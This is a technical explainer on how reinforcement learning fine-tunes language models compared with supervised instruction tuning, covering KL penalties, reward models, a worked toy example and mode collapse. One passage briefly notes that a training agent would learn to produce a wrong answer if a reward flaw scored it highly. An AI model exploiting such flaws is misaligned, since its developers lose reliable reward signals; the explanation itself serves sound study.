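# What reinforcement learning optimises in a language model, and how it differs from supervised instruction tuning

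## The stages of training before reinforcement learning begins

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. A language model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers rarely start with reinforcement learning. They first train the model on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and often also on judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning then works on the answers the model can write after those stages.

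### How a model gives a probability to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ … y_T for the tokens of the answer y:

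π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer consists of "It", "is", "Paris" and a special token that ends the answer. If the model gives these four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 (invented figures), the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.072. The end token counts as much as the others, so a model that names the right city but tends to continue writing afterwards gives this short answer a low probability.

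Long answers have very small probabilities. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.00003, and most real answers are longer and less predictable. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, a refresher for a course on this kind of training, points out that sums are also easier to differentiate, and that products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to represent.

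### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given an instruction, it continues the text as a document containing that instruction might continue, which may not mean answering it. The standard example is GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more requests of the same form, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old, according to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model guesses at a pattern as if the text were on a random webpage. A webpage with one such request could reasonably contain another.

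*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French. When asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point but did not select among the outputs, and they add that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. The base model could therefore already produce the useful answer, but it also assigned probability to continuations that nobody had asked for.

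A later and much stronger model shows the same mixture. In *Lecture 1*, Lambert prompted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Lambert notes that base models have since become more flexible because developers mix better data into the last part of their training.

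### Instruction tuning: imitating an answer

Instruction tuning, the most common use of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token. Each training example contains a prompt and one good answer. Lambert gives one in which the prompt is "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." and the answer is the haiku "Bright little goldfish / Finds a sunrise in each wave / Small bowl, endless hope".

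Training lowers a loss. For one record, the loss is the sum of −log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the answer's tokens. This sum equals −log π(y|x), so a lower loss means a higher probability for that exact answer. In the Paris example, the loss starts at 2.63. If training raises the four token probabilities to 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, the answer's probability rises from 0.072 to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

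Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but it uses different data and a mask that excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, describes a small training run on a base model of about a billion parameters. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers that separate the speakers. After a few hundred steps on about 10,000 human-written examples, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

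Imitation is limited by what the training records contain. The haiku is one of many acceptable poems, and the record does not include any information about which of its features made it good. Every token counts equally towards the loss, whether it is essential to the answer or could be replaced by another word. A person or another model also has to write the answer.

### Preference tuning: learning from comparisons

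Each record used in preference tuning contains a prompt, two answers and a judgement that one of them is better. In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The preferred answer is that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the rejected one is that light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The comparison gives a direction, away from vagueness, which a good answer on its own cannot give. It does not mean that the preferred answer is the best possible or that the rejected one is false.

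People also find it easier to compare texts than to score them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that human judges in early experiments struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of four texts instead.

One way to use the comparisons is to train a reward model on them. This is a second network, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual training rule ties differences between these numbers to the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

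P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the two answers score the same, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 0.5; if A scores two points more, it is 0.88. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes none of these predictions, so only the differences between scores matter. The scores also reflect the preferences of whoever made the comparisons. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the judges who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for a reward model to make confident errors about particular answers.

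### The terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy, π, is the language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reward, r(x, y), is a number that scores a whole answer y to a prompt x. A rollout is one answer, or one whole sequence of actions, sampled from the model during training. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over prompts from a collection and answers sampled from the policy itself.

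Reinforcement learning differs from instruction tuning in where the answers come from. In instruction tuning, the answers are fixed in advance, and training raises the probability that the model gives them. In reinforcement learning, the data set needs only prompts and a way to score the model's own answers, which change as the model changes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", since an answer that the model never produces never receives a score.

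In reinforcement learning, each token is formally an action, which the model chooses based on the prompt and the tokens written so far. The reward usually comes only at the end, as a score for the finished answer. Because there is no correct next token to copy, many scored rollouts are needed to determine which choices to make more likely.

The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer. For mathematics, the program compares the final result with a known answer, and for code, it runs a test suite. Training on rewards computed this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, uses the simplest form, in which the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

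In the strict sense, "on-policy" training uses answers that the current model itself has just produced. *Definitions*, the glossary of Lambert's textbook, notes that writers on preference tuning also apply the term loosely to answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, such as the instruction-tuned version. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented set of models and training recipes, uses the loose sense for pairs that compare answers from its instruction-tuned model with answers from other models. In this report, the term always has the strict sense.

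### KL divergence and the reference model

A policy that chases reward can drift a long way from where it began. To measure the drift, developers keep a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

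where the sum runs over the outcomes i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. Let p give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and let q give each 0.5. Then

KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL(q‖p) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

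The order therefore matters, and "KL distance" is a loose term. Suppose p assigns all its probability to the first of two answers and q assigns half to each. Then KL(p‖q) is log 2, about 0.69 nats, while KL(q‖p) is infinite because q assigns probability to an answer that has zero probability under p.

Reinforcement learning normally uses KL(π‖π_ref), with the policy first. This order gives a modest, finite penalty when the policy stops producing one of the reference model's two answers. The penalty is large when the policy starts producing an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Instruction tuning implicitly uses the opposite order, because lowering its loss is equivalent to lowering KL(data‖model), which penalises the model for giving little probability to any answer in the data.

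There are far too many possible answers to sum the formula over all of them. But KL(π‖π_ref) is also the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π, and training already draws such answers. Averaging that difference over the rollouts gives a noisy estimate, which can even be negative on a small sample.

The KL penalty puts this measure into the objective. Training then maximises the average over prompts of

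expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

and β sets how many points of reward one nat of drift costs. With β at zero the model may go wherever the reward leads. A very large β keeps it close to the reference whatever the reward.

### Two meanings of "after preference tuning"

Reinforcement learning is often described either as coming after preference tuning or as its last step, and these descriptions come from different periods. In the three-stage pipeline of 2022, known from OpenAI's InstructGPT, developers tuned a model on example answers, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to the model's answers. Reinforcement learning was the last step of preference tuning in this pipeline, because the comparisons affected the model only through it.

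Many open pipelines since late 2024 train on comparisons between answers in a separate stage, after tuning on example answers and before reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues used direct preference optimisation for this stage, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, and then ran reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, describes the same order.

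The two later stages had different effects on Lambert and colleagues' largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, according to their published scores. Preference tuning raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat answers, from 30.4% to 49.8%, but lowered its score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and the chat win rate only to 51.4%. These results come from one model and one training recipe, but they fit the training signals, since the preference comparisons reflected general taste and the checkable reward was given for correct results.

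This order is common but not fixed. *What Broke & Why* reports that when the tasks are checkable, developers often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what such training changes inside models, lists one open model, Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went from base model to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. Commercial pipelines are less linear. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, their developers keep updating the comparisons and reward models and rarely go through the stages only once.

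Both senses occur among the eight cases that follow. Reinforcement learning is itself the preference tuning in some of them, and in Olmo 3 it comes after a separate preference stage. Three questions apply to every case: what the training optimises, what, if anything, limits how far it changes the model, and why it normally comes after instruction tuning when at least one model was trained without that stage.

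## A worked example: one prompt, four answers, two kinds of training

A real model has too many possible answers to list the probability of each, so we start with a toy example that has one prompt and four answers. A is the model's usual answer, and it misses the point of the prompt. B and C are both correct. D is better than either, but the model rarely writes it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
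| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The expected reward at the start is 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.55.

The toy model keeps a score z for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

π(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training changes the scores. A real model scores one token at a time using parameters that all its answers share, so training on one answer also affects others in ways that this toy example leaves out.

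Both kinds of training use the gradient of log π(y), which is the direction of change in the scores that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. For a softmax, its component is 1 − π(y) for answer y and −π(i) for every other answer i.

### One step of imitation

Suppose a person writes B as the demonstration. The SFT loss is −log π(B), which is 1.20 at the start. In general, the loss and the direction that reduces it are

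loss = −E_data[ log π(y|x) ]

step = E_data[ ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where E_data is an average over the demonstrations, as in the derivation in *GFT* (2026). With B as the only demonstration, the step on the scores of A, B, C and D is

(−0.50, +0.70, −0.15, −0.05)

Adding the whole step to the scores, a much larger change than real training would make, gives probabilities of 0.280, 0.557, 0.119 and 0.044. C and D have both become less likely, although C is as good as the demonstration and D is the best answer. Imitation lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability, regardless of its quality. Repeating the step moves both B's probability and the expected reward towards 1, although D would have earned a reward of 2.

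### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward directly. Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

This is the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so training can estimate it by sampling answers and scoring them. The formula doesn't include the reward's derivative, so the reward can come from a test suite or a person as well as from a neural network.

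If the model happens to write B, the reward is 1 and the update is (−0.50, +0.70, −0.15, −0.05), the same as the imitation step. C gives (−0.50, −0.30, +0.85, −0.05). D has a reward of 2, which doubles its update to (−1.00, −0.60, −0.30, +1.90). A earns nothing and changes nothing. Weighting these four updates by how often the model writes each answer gives the expected step:

(−0.275, +0.135, +0.0675, +0.0725)

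Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on the same prompt. The difference is the advantage. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that a baseline reduces the noise of the updates without moving the optimum. With a baseline of 0.55, a rollout of A has an advantage of −0.55 and produces the update (−0.275, +0.165, +0.0825, +0.0275), which pushes A down directly. The expected step stays the same, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own answers. It also takes a compact form:

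expected change in the score of answer i = π(i) × (r(i) − average reward)

Adding this step to the scores gives probabilities of 0.405, 0.366, 0.171 and 0.057 and raises the expected reward from 0.55 to 0.65. The imitation step raised it further, to 0.76. Reinforcement learning can reach a higher expected reward in this example, though, because D's advantage stays positive until the average reward reaches 2, so repeated exact steps eventually concentrate the probability on D. Progress is slow at first, and B's score rises faster than D's because the model writes B six times as often. Real training also works from samples, and D has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 rollouts.

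### Differences between the two updates

In imitation, someone else chooses the training answer, so it can be one that the model almost never writes. If a person demonstrates D, the step is (−0.50, −0.30, −0.15, +0.95). If D instead earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn nothing, the expected policy-gradient step points in the same direction but is 20 times smaller, because the model writes D only once in 20 attempts. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) generalises this relation by writing the SFT gradient as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for matching the demonstration and 0 otherwise, with an extra weight of 1/π(y). The paper attributes weak generalisation to the large weights on unlikely demonstrations. The same weights let imitation quickly teach behaviour that the model rarely produces, which is one reason to use it before reinforcement learning.

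The updates also treat bad answers differently. Imitating B lowers the probability of both A and D, since the demonstration carries no information about either. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as policy-gradient training with a baseline of zero, which gives every demonstration the same, maximal advantage. Reinforcement learning with a baseline compares answers with one another, so it lowers the probability of A, which scored below average, and raises that of D, even though nobody supplied D as an example.

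∇ log π(y|x) is a sum with one term for each token in the answer. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) shows that SFT amounts to giving every token in the demonstration an advantage of 1. The basic policy gradient also includes every token, but multiplies each term by the advantage of the whole answer. If a model makes a mistake in a mathematical solution, corrects it and reaches the right result, training makes the mistake more likely along with the rest of the solution.

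Finally, supervised training on one demonstration of B lowers the probability of C, even though C is equally good. A developer who wants both has to include both in the data, in the proportions the model should learn. Reinforcement learning raises the probabilities of B, C and D in the same step, and nobody has to list the good answers beforehand.

### When imitation and reinforcement learning coincide

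Suppose the reward only distinguishes correct from incorrect, with 1 for B, C and D and 0 for A. With no baseline, incorrect rollouts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, and each correct rollout contributes ∇ log π(y|x), exactly as a demonstration would. The training step is therefore the same as SFT on the model's own correct answers:

E_{y∼π}[ r ∇ log π(y|x) ] = P(correct) × E_{y∼π, correct}[ ∇ log π(y|x) ]

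Half of the model's answers are correct, and among these B, C and D have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SFT on this mixture gives the step (−0.50, +0.30, +0.15, +0.05). The expected policy-gradient step is half of this, (−0.25, +0.15, +0.075, +0.025). The factor of 0.5 affects only the size of the step, and it disappears if SFT also divides by the total number of rollouts instead of the number of correct ones.

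Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* for a model that finds paths through a graph. It holds only for one step at a time, because after each update the model writes new answers, which may include correct ones it did not find before. SFT on a fixed set of filtered answers would settle at the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while reinforcement learning keeps changing its own training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) extends the result to cases where some of the correct answers come from another model and need extra weights to account for their origin.

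### The optimum under a KL penalty

Without a penalty, the highest possible expected reward comes from always answering D. The KL penalty, which OpenAI researchers applied to GPT-2 in 2019, changes this optimum. With the starting probabilities as the reference model π_ref, the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total, Z. The result is the tilted distribution:

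π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A short proof that this is the optimum appears in GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives

r(x, y) = β log π*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z

Substituting this for the reward in J cancels the terms in log π_ref and leaves

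J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals the tilted distribution π*. At this optimum, J equals β log Z. In the toy example, the optimum depends on β as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL(π‖π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.55 | 0 |
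| β = 1 | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 | 1.34 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, always answering D would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log 20, or 3.00 nats, for a total of −1.00. Leaving the model untrained gives 0.55, and the tilted distribution gives 0.74. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always answering D falls to 0.30, so concentrating on D is worthwhile. The formula for the tilted distribution uses only the ratio r/β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is also known.

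B and C have the same reward, so the tilt multiplies both by the same factor and they keep their 2:1 ratio at every β. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero for any finite reward. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but a tiny probability has a similar effect in practice if the answer never appears in a rollout. *SAGE* (2026) describes this problem for rare correct solutions, which the tilt leaves rare relative to common solutions that are equally correct.

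The first training step from the reference model is the same for every β, because the KL penalty has zero gradient when the trained model and the reference are identical. As the trained model moves away, the penalty subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each answer. Training reaches equilibrium when this adjusted reward is equal for all answers, which also defines the tilted distribution.

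Practical training only approximates this objective. Shah and colleagues examined common ways to estimate the KL penalty from samples and found that several give the wrong gradient even when their estimate of the KL divergence is right on average. Subtracting log π − log π_ref from the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting the same quantity directly in the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. GRPO, a common algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, is often used with a version that also has a biased gradient. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of seven and eight billion parameters on competition mathematics, the settings with unbiased gradients did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

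### The two directions of KL divergence

Because J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), KL-penalised training minimises KL(π‖π*), the divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution. This differs from the penalty, which is KL(π‖π_ref).

SFT minimises a divergence in the opposite direction. For demonstrations with distribution "data",

KL(data‖π) = E_data[ log data(y|x) ] − E_data[ log π(y|x) ]

Training cannot change the first term, and the second, with its minus sign, is the SFT loss. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert connects the direction of the KL divergence to the source of the samples. SFT averages over the data, while reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own answers. Researchers call the SFT direction forward KL and the other reverse KL.

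Textbooks describe forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability. An invented example with three answers shows why. The target distribution gives two good answers a probability of 0.495 each and a bad answer 0.01. Suppose the model can represent only two distributions, an even one with one third for each answer and a peaked one with 0.98 for one good answer and 0.01 for each of the others.

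| | Even spread | Peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(target‖model) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Reverse KL, KL(model‖target) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the even spread, because the peaked model gives almost no probability to an answer that has half of the target's probability. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked model, because the even spread produces the bad answer a third of the time, and reverse KL penalises that more heavily than ignoring one of the good answers.

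These descriptions assume a model that cannot match its target. The four-answer softmax can match any distribution, so minimising KL in either direction would give the same policy if the target were the same. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a target that has two peaks. A single bell curve settles on one peak when fitted by reverse KL and stretches across both when fitted by forward KL, but a flexible distribution reproduces both peaks either way. They also show that minimising KL(π*‖π) amounts to SFT on answers drawn from the tilted distribution. At β = 1, SFT on a data set with 24% A, 39% B, 19% C and 18% D would therefore give the toy model the same policy as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Such data is hard to obtain for a real model, and methods that fine-tune on a model's own high-scoring answers approximate it.

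Measured drift also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, KL(π‖π_ref) for the toy optimum is 2.99 nats, and it can never exceed log 20 because the reference model gave even the rarest answer a probability of 0.05. KL(π_ref‖π) is 11.5 nats, since the policy has almost eliminated the answers that the reference model usually wrote. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in real training, where raising β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but reduced KL(π_ref‖π) much more slowly. A low KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty, therefore does not guarantee that the model still covers everything it used to write.

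### An agent maximising reward, or a Bayesian update

One reading of this mathematics treats the language model as an agent. Its answers are actions, training makes it better at choosing actions that earn reward, and the KL penalty discourages changes in its behaviour. This reading fits the way training proceeds, through attempts, scores and adjustments. It also explains why β = 0 leads to D alone, since without the penalty an agent has no reason to choose anything but the best action. By the same reasoning, if a flaw in the reward gave A a score of 3, the agent would learn to write A.

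Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, propose that the tilted distribution can also be read as a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior belief. The tilted distribution has exactly this form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

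Subtracting 2 from every reward in the toy example leaves the optimum unchanged and puts every likelihood between 0 and 1, so each can be read as the probability that the answer is acceptable. At β = 1, the likelihoods for A, B, C and D become 0.135, 0.368, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.068, 0.110, 0.055 and 0.050, and dividing by the total of 0.283 gives the β = 1 row of the table. This row is the posterior, which is the distribution of the reference model's answers given that the answer is acceptable.

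The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty has this form and why the optimum keeps some of the original model's fluency and variety. It also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, you could sample answers from the reference model and keep each with a probability equal to its likelihood. At β = 1, this would keep 28% of the answers, and those would follow the tilted distribution exactly, without any training. Reinforcement learning builds the same preference into the model's parameters, so answers no longer have to be discarded.

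Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone collapses the distribution, even if the reward is perfect and the model explores every answer. Some methods outside reinforcement learning also work well by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. They conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a distribution. This argument explains less about recent training with β = 0, which can produce capable agents. The Bayesian reading doesn't apply there, because r/β is undefined and the reference model disappears from the objective. Lambert likewise notes that the reverse KL identity does not apply to training on checkable rewards without a KL penalty.

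Even with a penalty, the posterior describes the optimum, not how training reaches it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β, and it also does not predict which answers a training run will find. The agent reading is more useful for those questions because it describes which answers the model samples and what rewards they receive. Both readings use the same equations, so neither implies anything about whether a trained model wants reward.

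### Loss of variety at the optimum

In practice, a KL penalty gives only a weak guarantee that a model will vary its answers, though it is often described as protection against a model that gives the same answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) formally derives that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. That probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, the toy optimum still produces A, but only about twice in 100 million attempts.

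GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual objective often asks for a narrow distribution, so that a perfect optimiser would also lose variety. Their argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

When two answers are equally likely under the reference model and β is small, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. With β = 0.001, which the researchers describe as a common value, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

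When two answers have the same reward, the second term is zero and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Checkable rewards usually give every correct answer the same score, so an unusual correct solution remains as unlikely relative to the standard one as it was before training, whatever the value of β. In the toy example, B stays twice as likely as C. When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely after training. D becomes more likely than B when β falls below 1/log 6, or about 0.56.

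GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model of three billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. They repeated the training with the ordinary objective at several values of β, and all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most produced 1, which the original model was more likely to write. The formula explains the preference for 1 but not all of the lost variety. At the exact optimum, the model would still write both numbers in their original ratio, and no run would settle on 2. Something in training before the optimum is reached must therefore also reduce variety.

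*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) identifies one such mechanism in training without a KL term. The expected change in an answer's score is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good answers gains more. In the toy example, a single step of reinforcement learning increases the ratio of B to C from 2 to 2.14, and B's larger share then gives it a larger gain at the next step. In a grid task with four equally good regions, training with GRPO concentrated most of the probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. Sinha and colleagues present the collapse as inevitable even with KL regularisation, but their proof covers only the expected reward. A KL penalty pulls the ratio of B to C back towards 2.

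Wang and colleagues found a further cause, which operates even after every answer is correct. With a 0/1 reward and no baseline, each update still raises the probability of whichever correct answer the model has just written. These updates cancel on average, but their random effects accumulate and make the distribution less even. They trained a small transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node graph. Without a KL penalty, it reached perfect accuracy on the training pairs but eventually wrote only one path for each pair, although other paths were also correct.

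Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. Their derivation considers the limit in which the target puts all its probability on the best answer. Forward KL would lead to the same single answer, so the derivation supports GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the target at least as well as it supports blaming reverse KL. Li and colleagues propose matching the policy to a softer target over each group of sampled answers. On a text benchmark of hard optimisation problems, this raised the average solution quality from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9%. The method changes both the target and the measure of distance, so the gain doesn't show which of them caused the collapse.

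GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by adjusting the rewards. They choose a threshold for a good answer, take the good answer that is most likely under the reference model, and raise the rewards of the other good answers so that all of them are equally likely at the optimum. With β = 1 and a threshold of 1, the toy rewards for B, C and D become 1, 1.69 and 2.79. At the optimum, B, C and D then each have a probability of 0.277, and A has 0.170. In many runs of the number task with this change, the model learned to write 1 and 2 almost equally often. A drawback of the threshold is that D no longer gets any credit for being better than B.

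A stronger KL penalty is the simpler remedy, but it also has a drawback. In Wang and colleagues' graph experiment, it preserved a variety of correct paths but lowered accuracy on the training pairs. The toy example has the same trade-off, since the optimum at β = 1 produces B and C regularly but still gives the wrong answer, A, 24% of the time. The penalty preserves the reference model's mistakes along with its variety, so it is more useful when the reference model is already good.

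## GPT-2 in 2019: the KL penalty, and the difference a supervised start makes

GPT-2 was a base model that OpenAI trained on web text. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the 774-million-parameter version more likely to write text that people preferred. Two of their four tasks were to continue a passage from a book, in a happy style for one and a vividly descriptive style for the other. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR data set and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For the summaries, they ran reinforcement learning on both the pretrained model and a version that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries. The comparison is early evidence on whether supervised training should come first.

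### A reward with a penalty inside it

Labellers working for the company Scale AI read a prompt and four possible texts and picked the best one. The reward model learned to predict their choices with a four-text version of the formula for comparing two answers:

P(labeller picks y_b) = exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σ_i exp(r(x, y_i))

The researchers then rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the original model. This makes β easier to compare between runs.

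Reinforcement learning sampled two million texts, while the reward model had learned from 60,000 human choices at most. Almost every score was therefore a guess about a text that no person had judged. The policy trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

ρ is the paper's name for the reference model, π_ref. If a text is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its reward falls by β × log 20, or about 0.3 points at β = 0.1. If it is less likely under the policy, its reward rises. Averaged over the policy's own texts, this gives the usual KL penalty.

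Ziegler and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier papers. In one of them, *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a small network trained to predict the next note in a collection of songs, and rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the original network as a reference. When they trained on the rules alone, the average log-probability of the new melodies' notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65. That is a probability of 0.026 per note, which the researchers compare to choosing at random among the 38 available options. The network now followed the rules but had lost most of what it had learned from the songs. The versions that also took account of the frozen copy's probabilities stayed closer to the songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

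Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same kind of penalty to chatbots and pointed out that it has two parts:

−log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = log ρ(y|x) − log π(y|x)

The log ρ term favours text that is likely under the reference. The −log π term favours a policy that spreads its probability over many texts, and the term's average is the policy's entropy, a measure of variety.

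### What the penalty is for

One of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is to keep the model from settling on a single high-scoring text, as happens in the four-answer example without a penalty. *SuperHF* (2023) illustrates this with two training runs that differ only in the penalty, although it uses repeated supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. The model trained without the penalty reached the highest rewards but gave nearly the same answer every time. Adding the penalty lowered the rewards slightly and kept the answers almost as varied as the original model's.

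The penalty also keeps the policy producing texts that the reward model can score reliably. At first, people chose only among texts from the original model, so the reward model's scores for very different texts had no basis in the data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give the same reason for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's follow-up project. Ziegler and colleagues also addressed this problem in their main summarisation models by collecting more human choices as the policy changed and retraining the reward model 19 times during each run.

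The third reason applies only to the style tasks. The instructions asked labellers for the most "positive and happy" continuation and did not mention grammar or relevance to the passage, so the reward left these out. The researchers relied on the penalty for both, because it kept the model close to the reference model, which already wrote coherent English.

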